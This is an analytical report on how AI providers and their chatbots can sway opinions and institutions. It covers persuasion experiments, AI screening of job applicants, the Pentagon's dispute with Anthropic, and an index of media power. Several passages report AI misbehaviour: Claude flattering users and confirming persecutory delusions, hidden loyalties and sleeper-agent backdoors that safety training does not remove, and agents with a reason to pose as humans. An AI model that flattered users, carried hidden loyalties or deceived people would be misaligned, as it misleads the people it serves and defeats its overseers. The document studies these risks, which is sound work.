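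In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. This suggests that people act on what the model tells them, at least when doing so costs them less than a pound.

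### Slant that nobody announces

The relevant experiments are those in which a chatbot slants its answers to ordinary requests, because an operator who wants to shift opinion is unlikely to have it announce that it is arguing for a candidate.

In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters researched candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone saw the same pages, but in an order that favoured one candidate or the other. Voters moved towards the favoured candidate, and many showed no sign of noticing the bias. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect and argued that it could decide close elections.

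Critics objected that most participants were Americans reading about an Australian election. These participants knew nothing about the candidates, had no campaign going on around them and used a single unfamiliar website for a few minutes. Epstein and Robertson partly answered this with a final experiment on voters during India's 2014 election, which also found an effect. But those voters still reported their preferences straight after a single search. The experiments show that ranking can matter to people who are undecided and have little else to go on, but not that a real search company has swung an election. Epstein's wider claims are weakest where they rely on that further step.

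In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that nobody had told to persuade them. The models leaned towards the Democrat, and the voters shifted towards the Democrat on average after the conversations. A model's default lean can therefore influence voters, but the experiment didn't measure how much an operator could influence them by changing that lean, because all the participants talked to models that leaned the same way.

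Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to an operator's choice. They randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model, then asked them to form opinions on little-known policies and to divide up a city's budget. Participants moved towards their model's slant, even when it ran against their own party. The neutral model provides the baseline that Dahl's definition of power requires, so we can attribute the difference to the slant. However, the researchers chose obscure policies so that participants would start with few opinions, which probably made the effect larger than it would be on abortion or immigration.

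Slanted help with writing can also shift opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their views in a survey afterwards. Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found the same effect on political issues, and warning people about the bias did not remove it. Unlike someone arguing with a chatbot, who knows that there is an argument, a person who accepts a suggested sentence may feel that it was their own idea.

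### From a paid survey to ordinary use

All of these experiments studied people who had agreed to take part. No field experiment published in 2026 or earlier seems to have randomly assigned people a slanted or an unslanted chatbot and followed them through weeks of ordinary use, so for now any figure for a real operator's effect is an extrapolation. Providers could already run such an experiment, since they routinely test new versions on a fraction of their users. Outsiders would need a provider's cooperation, or participants willing to install a modified chatbot.

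Several things should make the real effect smaller than the laboratory one. Participants in the expert study spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy question, and the researchers paid them. Participants in the 2025 study averaged seven exchanges when two were enough to be paid, so the discussions evidently interested many of them. But they had signed up for a survey, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe would find it odd if it started discussing rail nationalisation.

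An operator's slant mostly reaches people on topics they raise themselves, and few Americans asked chatbots about the midterms. Those who do ask about politics may be easier to persuade on subjects they know less about, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow review evidence of this pattern. In Russia, for example, NTV had its largest effect on voters with little political knowledge. A slanted answer about a county assessor should therefore have more effect than one about a president, because the voter may have heard nothing else about the assessor.

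Participants usually heard from one advocate, while voters in a campaign hear from both sides and from their families. If both campaigns used equally good models, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the provider would still have influence, because it decides which positions its model will argue for. It could favour one side even if both had paid for the same service.

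The evidence on awareness of bias is mixed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. It persuaded people less when they had been led to see it as politically biased. Similarly, DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study in which newspaper endorsements moved voters only when the newspaper endorsed a candidate from outside its usual party, presumably because readers had already discounted the predictable endorsements.

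Knowing that a machine is trying to persuade you is a much weaker defence. Lin's participants knew this and still changed their views. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People seem to resist a source because they think it is against their side, rather than because it is artificial. This gives an operator a reason not to disclose a slant. A public audit showing which way a model leans could therefore reduce the effect of that lean, even if the operator changed nothing.

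The most important reason to discount these effects is that they fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the expert study, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

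A lasting shift of two points is still remarkable for a single conversation, and politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain it. But most of the effect had faded, so an operator who wanted votes would do best to change the answers shortly before polling day, which is easy to do with a system prompt. A newspaper owner can also change the editorial line in the last week of a campaign, but every reader could see the change.

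### Reasons the effect could be larger

Experiments usually measure one or two conversations, and people use chatbots for years. Suppose each slanted answer moves a user by d points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many answers the shift approaches

d / (1 − r)

If 80% of an answer's effect survives from one week to the next, about 40% is left after four weeks, which is close to what the 2025 study found. At that rate, one slanted answer a week would eventually build up to five times the effect of a single answer, or five points if each answer moved people by one. The shift would start to fade once the slanted answers stopped.

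This is optimistic from the operator's point of view because it assumes that the tenth answer works as well as the first. Advertising studies going back to 1912 find diminishing returns when people see the same advertisement repeatedly. A chatbot can bring new facts each time, which might slow the decline, but nobody has tested this effect over months. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

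Trust is another reason. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, while a regular user may have relied on the same chatbot for medical questions and job applications. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a parallel among investors. Financial analysts whose banks do business with the companies they assess give rosier recommendations. Large institutions ignored these analysts' advice to buy, but small investors followed it as if it were impartial. Most chatbot users, like those small investors, have little idea what a provider might gain from a particular answer.

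People cannot easily tell when a model is making things up. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Of these reasons, personal tailoring has had the most publicity and has the least evidence behind it. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information about the user, from a statement of the user's opinion to training on the user's age, party and ideology. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results don't settle the question,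 because an assistant that remembers a year of conversations knows far more about the user than these models did. Tailoring could also weaken a slant that an operator wanted everyone to receive. In the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party.

The reasons to expect a smaller effect look better supported than the reasons to expect a larger one. Researchers have directly measured how persuasion fades and how little people use chatbots for politics, while the case that repetition and trust increase the effect rests on arithmetic and analogy. For one slanted answer to an ordinary user, a lasting shift of well under two points seems a reasonable guess. There isn't enough evidence to guess the effect on a daily user who depends on the same chatbot for everything.

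### What people let Claude decide

Research on real conversations gives some idea of how many such users there are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

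To protect privacy, the researchers used software to read the conversations and worked from summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

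Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture or on health, and under 1% of those on software development, the largest category.

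These figures count conversations that could do harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user who acted on a false belief or came back to express regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or misdirected actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

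The usual mechanism was flattery, in which Claude agreed emphatically with what the user already believed. In some conversations, it "confirmed" that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. Users tended to seek out this agreement and build on it in whatever direction they were already heading. An operator with an aim would push many people the same way, so these findings are not evidence that Anthropic was steering anyone. The study also had no comparison condition, so it cannot show how a different version of Claude would have affected the same users.

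Anthropic's choices in training could still have contributed. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. OpenAI had blamed a training signal based on such ratings for an April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of program that providers use to score answers during training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. In feedback that users sent to Anthropic, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who send feedback may also have changed.

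In the cases most relevant to operator influence, users asked Claude what to write to a partner or a date, sent the text word for word and came back for the next message, sometimes more than fifty times in one conversation. A few later regretted it, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". An operator could change what these users did without changing their opinions, because they were already sending whatever Claude wrote.

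## Influence through delegated work and withdrawn access

Someone who has Claude write their messages to a date and sends them unedited has delegated a small job to it. Employers, banks and armed forces delegate larger ones when they have a model screen applicants, rank suppliers, write code or sort intelligence. The operator's settings then shape the outcome even if nobody's opinion changes. Institutions that delegate work also come to depend on the model, so an operator can influence them by threatening to take it away.

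### From a setting to an outcome

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications and has a model screen 80% of them. The provider updates the model, and the new version gives a different verdict on 5% of the applications it screens. The employer's staff reverse one in ten of those changed verdicts. The update has then changed the result for 360 people (10,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9).

More generally, let q be the share of decisions an institution delegates, s the share of those that a new setting alters, and o the share of altered decisions that people override. Then

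share of outcomes changed = q × s × (1 − o)

An auditor can estimate s by running both versions on the same applications. Estimating q and o takes records from inside the institution.

Surveys are a poor guide to q because they measure use. The 38% of employed Americans who told Pew that they use chatbots for work include people who only use them for minor tasks, such as finding a synonym. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who turns staff away if they haven't run their work through AI at least once. That rule ensures that staff use AI but doesn't show how much of the work the model determined. A better measure would be the share of cases in which the model's recommendation became the decision without anyone opening the file.

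Even that would miss work the model does before a decision. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* describes how US defence staff fed satellite images and other data into Claude and similar models through Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence platform, to identify possible military targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A commander who reads such a brief still makes the decision, so q is zero, but the model has helped determine what the commander knows.

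Override rates are easier to count but harder to interpret. If staff reverse 2% of recommendations, the model may be very good or the staff may be clicking "accept" without reading. More overriding isn't always better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test and found that managers who more often overrode its recommendations hired people who left sooner. The overall override rate also differs from o, the share of verdicts changed by the update that staff reverse. Staff could reverse 30% of all recommendations for ordinary reasons, such as an applicant's working hours, and still miss every verdict that the update changed. To estimate o, a researcher could slip the applications on which the model's old and new versions disagree into the staff's normal queue and count the reversals.

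Delegation matters more when many institutions use the same model. Suppose an applicant tries five employers, each of which rejects 60% of applicants. If they decide independently, all five will reject about 8% of applicants (0.6⁵). If they use one model with the same settings, all five could reject the same 60%. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this as

homogenisation = share whom every institution rejects / share expected if they decided independently

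In this example the ratio is 0.60/0.078, or 7.7. Human recruiters' decisions are also correlated, since most recruiters prefer qualified applicants, so the fairest comparison is with the same employers before they adopted the model.

Buying from different providers may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. But a shared provider adds a separate problem, because it can change every customer's decisions on the same day. Comparing employers that share a provider would not reveal the change, since their decisions would all have shifted together.

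An operator's influence can last longer through code than through other delegated work. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Maven contains prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a model writes a rule for sorting cases, the rule keeps running after the customer switches to another model.

### Whom models help

A model also affects an outcome when it drafts one manager's plan for promotion and refuses to draft a rival's. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, help with such requests. It used 576 requests about power and 192 control requests that a model might decline for other reasons. The power requests concerned things like wealth, rank and legal standing, in settings from the workplace to diplomacy. None of them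 specified a method, so a model could object only to the goal.

| Type of request | What the user wants | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else to lose power, with no gain for the user | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To gain power by taking it from someone | 23.6% |
| Control | Something unrelated to power, such as dark fiction | 20.3% |

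Of the three power types, all 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often. The refusal rate for power grabbing was six percentage points higher than the other two rates combined, so the models seem to treat it as worse than the sum of its two parts. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Martorell and colleagues found no such rise in the control requests.

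They then varied the nationalities of the user and the other party. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others, with the odds of refusal 16% lower for power grabbing and 21% lower for disempowerment. When nobody stood to lose, models slightly favoured American users, mostly when the other party came from a rival country. Models showed no overall lean for or against China, although they were more reluctant to help Chinese users take power from China's allies or neutral countries than to help users from those countries take power from China.

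These asymmetries did not follow the developer's country, so they don't seem to come from companies favouring their own governments. They are also small. Across the pooled matchups between the American and Chinese sides, swapping the sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. The countries on China's side are poorer and less democratic on average, which may explain part of the pattern.

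Claiming to be an AI agent had a larger effect, roughly doubling the odds that a model would refuse a request about power. This could matter for delegated work, because a person's software assistant may get less help from another company's model than the person would. The difference also gives agents an incentive to pose as humans.

The study has several limits. Each model got one message and gave one answer, so the refusal rates don't show what a user could get by asking again. The researchers switched off reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write before answering. A preliminary check on eight models suggested that models refuse less often with it on. A single AI judge graded all 495,936 responses, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60. The requests involved no illegal or harmful means, so the results may not apply to requests from someone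 planning a coup.

PowerBench shows whom models help at one fixed setting, so it can't measure an operator's power. But the models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, which suggests that refusal rates can vary widely depending on how providers train their models. Repeating the requests under different settings would show how much of that variation an operator can produce.

### Replacing people who could say no

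People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. *AI-enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power without most of these people, even in an established democracy. It describes three developments that would make this easier, though a plotter would not necessarily need all three: AI staff who obey a leader completely, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

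One concern is that a head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow orders people would refuse. One objection is that armies and ministries adopt technology slowly and still need people for work done in person, so for years many people would still be able to refuse. That is a good reason to doubt an early coup, but a leader may not need to replace everyone. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup tend to join the side they expect to win. A leader with a partly automated force could convince the remaining soldiers that the leader's side will win.

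Another objection is that developers can train models to refuse, as a conscientious officer would. Models already refuse some requests, but in PowerBench they helped with most requests to take power from a whole society. Providers can also train refusals away, and customers may press them to. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since a refusal during an operation could get people killed. But suppliers that want the next contract now have a reason to sell a model that never refuses, which makes the objection weaker than it was in 2025.

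A hidden loyalty is a disposition, concealed from users and auditors, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company's leader who has a hidden loyalty to himself or herself trained into a model that the army later installs in its robots. The robots pass their security tests and then act for that leader. Experiments support part of this scenario. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

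However, reacting to a date is much simpler than recognising, in an unfamiliar situation, what would help one person seize power. A model would have to recognise this reliably without revealing its loyalty in millions of ordinary conversations. The plotters would also have to hide the training from colleagues and get the model past auditors looking for hidden loyalties. No public evidence shows that any deployed model has one. Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's posts was a bias towards one person, but users could see it in the model's reasoning. The evidence for hidden loyalties is therefore the weakest of the three, though a successful one would by definition leave little evidence.

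Exclusive access gives a few people in a company or government capabilities that nobody else has, such as breaking into computers or planning a campaign. The main objection is that the advantage ends when rivals catch up, but a three-month lead might be long enough for a coup, and the gap could widen if the leading company uses its best model to build the next one. Safety policy makes exclusive access harder to avoid, because restricting a dangerous model to a small group keeps it from criminals but also gives that group an advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing these models with several parties that can watch each other, which reduces the advantage but creates more places where someone could steal or misuse the model.

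### What it would cost to lose access

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson gave a rule for relationships in which one side can withhold something the other needs:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A provides, and shrinks as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. A usually depends on B as well, so A's influence over B depends on the difference between the two. For example, a provider that relies on one customer for half its income has little to threaten that customer with.

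For an institution that uses a model, a rough estimate of dependence in money is

D = S + (v − a) × (T − N)

S is the one-off cost of switching, v is the model's monthly value to the institution, and a is the monthly value of the best immediate substitute. T is the number of months needed to bring a replacement up to the old standard, and N is the notice period. If N is longer than T, the second term is zero.

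Suppose a model saves a hospital $100,000 a month. A rival's model would save $70,000 a month at first and take six months to match the old one, and switching would cost $200,000. If the provider withdrew the model without notice, the hospital would lose $380,000, which is the switching cost plus $30,000 a month for six months. Two months' notice would cut the loss to $320,000. If the hospital had no substitute for six months, it would lose $800,000. The provider could extract roughly these sums, through higher prices or unwelcome terms, before the hospital did better by leaving.

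The hospital could measure *a* directly by switching the model off for a day, much as it tests its emergency generators, and recording which work slows down and which stops. *T* is harder to measure in a drill because staff may take weeks to learn a new model's mistakes.

Models with downloadable weights limit how much a provider can take away, since nobody can recall a copy that a customer already holds. A useful measure of this limit is the lag, the number of months before an open model matches what the best closed models could do. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. If that still held, a hospital whose work needs only the abilities of last year's best model could replace it with an open one, provided it had the computers and staff to run it, but a bank that needs the newest model to find security flaws before attackers do could not make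 the same switch. Lag estimates come from general tests, and a customer's own software may work badly with an open model, so the lag is weak evidence about S or T.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public test of these quantities began with a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, to agree not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to remove them. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

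Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier, according to Fortune (2026). The order to remove Anthropic's technology allowed exemptions for critical work only where "no viable alternative exists" (CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

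Estimates of the time needed to replace Claude varied widely, partly because people were measuring different things. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the technical swap would take minutes, but retraining the staff would take much longer. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

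| Measure of the time to replace Claude | Length |
|---|---|
| Exchanging one model for another on a network | Minutes |
| Hegseth's deadline | About 180 days |
| From Hegseth's order to the Pentagon's statement that it had stopped | 220 days |
| Saunders's estimate for certifying a replacement system | 12 to 18 months |

The 220-day figure relies on the Pentagon's own account. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September for intelligence and for operations against Iran. After the BBC asked, the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped. Michael's account and the BBC's could both be true if the last 10% included the most important work, but this is hard to tell from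 outside.

Opinions on what the department lost also differ. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. An IT contractor had told Military Times in March that Claude was the best and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Neither is neutral, because Michael wanted the move to look like a success and contractors had built their systems around Claude. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed restrictions on the government platform, such as the lack of agents and email access, so much of that gap was not due to model quality.

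The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude, but Anthropic still didn't get the terms it wanted. Emerson's rule helps explain this, because the government had power over Anthropic too. It could bar defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, which threatened far more business than one contract worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, add that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. The controls restricted access to models that the government didn't make or run. Anthropic doesn't appear to have cut off the Pentagon, whose staff used Claude throughout the dispute.

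The courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge called it unlawful retaliation in August. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, sided with the government two to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. But the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law did.

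In effect, the majority treated a provider's influence as a security risk, whether or not the provider had used it. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train and update their models. If the Pentagon applied this reasoning consistently, it could buy only models that it had trained itself or could fully inspect.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

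### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular programming tool, began with the provider threatening to leave, whereas in the Pentagon case the customer left. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company was not confident that SpaceX would obey the terms of service, since Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

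OpenAI also said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. Ordinary users might not notice this milder form of withdrawal, because the product keeps working even as it falls further behind its rivals with each release.

OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would hurt developers most. Each developer was probably less dependent than the Pentagon had been, because they could choose another company's model inside Cursor or use OpenAI's models through a different tool. Cursor's new owner had more to lose if enough developers left.

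The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will get access to the whole GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra models, and that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

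Neither side has published the terms of the deal, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used the threat to get better ones. OpenAI may have needed the deal too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. If both guesses are right, the companies depended on each other about equally, and neither could have pressed the other very hard for better terms.

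### Will dependence become permanent?

*Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (OECD, 2024) warns that limited access to data and computing power could keep new companies out, and that firms already strong in related markets could use their position to favour their own AI. According to Clubic, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. SpaceX also sells Grok, a competitor to Claude. A provider that can withdraw service from its customers may therefore depend on a rival for its own computing power.

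The opposing argument is that AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, as with water pipes. The cost of training a leading model does favor a monopoly, because each extra competitor has to pay it again. But every answer also requires computing power, models have different strengths, and customers can use more than one. The leading model also keeps changing. Michael said the lead shifts every month, maybe every week. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems.

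The second argument looks stronger as a description of the market in 2026. It could weaken if training costs rise until only one or two companies can afford them, or if data centre owners start refusing to serve competitors. It is also less reassuring for individual customers than it seems. Even in a market with eight good suppliers, a hospital may need a year to switch, and during that year its provider has much the same hold over it as a monopolist would. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Michael's remedy was to use several models at once, and he called the Pentagon's reliance on a single one a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Using several costs more in normal times because someone has to certify and maintain models that the institution may rarely need, so a hospital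 with a tight budget will be tempted not to do it.

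## Combining control, reach and effect into one measure

Control is measured in bits, reach in shares of the population, effect in points on an opinion scale, and dependence in dollars, so a regulator who wants to know whether one provider has too much influence can't add them up. Economists who study the press had a similar problem, and one of them, Andrea Prat of Columbia University, dealt with it by expressing a news owner's power in votes.

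### The media power index

Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a news organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. Suppose that two candidates, A and B, are standing, and B would win a share s of the vote if all news were unbiased. An owner with attention share a (its average portion of people's news sources) then slants everything it controls towards A. The index assumes that the owner wins over a share of voters equal to its attention share. B keeps only the remainder of its support:

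B's vote = (1 − a)s

The owner can stop B from winning as long as this is no more than half. The limit is where (1 − a)s = ½, so s = 1/(2(1 − a)). With unbiased news, B would have beaten A by s − (1 − s), which is 2s − 1. Substituting the limit for s gives the largest gap the owner could close:

media power index = a/(1 − a)

An owner with a 20% attention share could close a gap of 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. The slant would turn a 62.5% to 37.5% win for B into a tie. Only 12.5% of voters would have to switch from B to A, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

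This result depends on several pessimistic assumptions. Voters don't notice the slant or switch to another source, rival outlets carry on as before, and the owner doesn't care about losing money or reputation. To relax them, suppose that only a share v of voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value, while the slant has no effect on the rest. The index becomes

va/(1 − va)

If a quarter of voters are naive, the owner with a 20% attention share can close a gap of about 5 points instead of 25.

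The worst case can exceed even a/(1 − a). An earlier draft of *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) varied how many news items each voter remembers. The formula above describes voters who remember one item each, so a source that supplies a quarter of someone's news has a one in four chance of deciding that person's vote. A voter who remembers many items goes with the majority of them. Suppose a source that supplies a quarter of that voter's news reports only good news about A, and 40% of the items from other sources favour A. Then 55% of the items the voter remembers favour A (25% plus 40% of 75%), so the slanted source has decided the vote. When Prat allowed for this in American data from 2012, the owners' scores roughly doubled, but their ranking barely changed.

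### Scores for news owners in 36 countries

In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat calculated the index from a survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries in early 2017. The survey asked people which news sources they had used in the past week, and they named 7.4 on average. Kennedy and Prat grouped the sources by owner and assumed that people divide their attention equally among their sources.

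| Owner | Country | Reach | Attention share | Largest gap it could close, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Taiwan | 45% | 26.1% | 35.4 |
| BBC | UK | 79% | 25.1% | 33.6 |
| MediaCorp | Singapore | 83% | 22.4% | 28.8 |
| ORF | Austria | 86% | 21.6% | 27.6 |
| News Corp | US | 46% | 10.4% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | US | 52% | 5.8% | 6.2 |

Naver's score looks doubtful because it would require Naver's users in Taiwan to have given it more than half of their attention on average, although people there used 9.5 sources each. If the Naver figure is wrong, the BBC had the highest score of any owner. Under worst-case assumptions, the BBC could have turned a 34-point defeat into a tie by moving 17% of votes. Facebook reached more Americans than News Corp did but had about half as much power, because Facebook's users got news from more sources.

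In every country, at least one owner had an attention share of 8% or more. Even if only a quarter of voters were naive, every country would still have an owner who could close a two-point gap. Competition regulators could easily miss this influence. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for British news, calculated from attention shares, was 1,268, below the 1,500 at which American authorities began to call a market moderately concentrated.

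A high score doesn't mean the BBC slants its news. Kennedy and Prat found that public broadcasters with larger attention shares tended to be more independent of politicians, possibly because viewers leave broadcasters they consider biased. If chatbot users behave the same way, a provider that openly slants its answers could lose users, and some of its power with them.

The scores also depend heavily on the survey. In a face-to-face survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, the BBC scored 65 points instead of 34. News Corp scored 22 in an American phone survey and 12 in the online one, although the surveys were five years apart and audiences may have changed. People who answer online surveys tend to use more news sources, which lowers the attention share of each. An index for chatbots would have the same problem, since all their users are online.

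### A worked estimate for a chatbot

Suppose that 8% of voters ask chatbots about an election. One provider's chatbot answers 60% of these people, and each of them also uses three other sources. These inputs are hypothetical, though the 8% matches Pew's figure for the 2026 midterms. The provider reaches 4.8% of voters, and its attention share is

a = 0.08 × 0.60 × ¼ = 1.2%

The index is 0.012/0.988, so the largest gap the provider could close is about 1.2 points. That is less than a twentieth of the BBC's score.

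A second way to estimate the provider's influence starts from the effect on its users. Suppose that a slant in favour of A makes 3 in every 100 of them switch from B to A. Then

votes moved = 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.14%

and the margin between the candidates changes by twice that, or about 0.29 points. In an election with 10 million voters, the provider would have 480,000 users, of whom 14,400 would switch, and the margin would change by 28,800 votes. The worst-case gap would be about 121,000 votes.

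Both estimates use the same 480,000 people but differ in how many of them change sides. The index assumes a quarter of users follow the slant, because the chatbot is one of their four sources. About half of that quarter would have voted for A anyway, so about 13 in 100 users switch, compared with 3 in 100 in the second estimate.

Nobody has measured the true number for a deployed chatbot. The table shows what different assumptions would imply.

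| Assumption | Users who switch, per 100 | Change in the margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% of voters are naive (Prat's estimate from Fox News) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 in 100 users switch | 3 | 0.29 |
| Fox News's persuasion rate of 11.6% | 6 | 0.56 |
| Media power index | 13 | 1.2 |
| Every user follows the slant | 53 | 5.0 |

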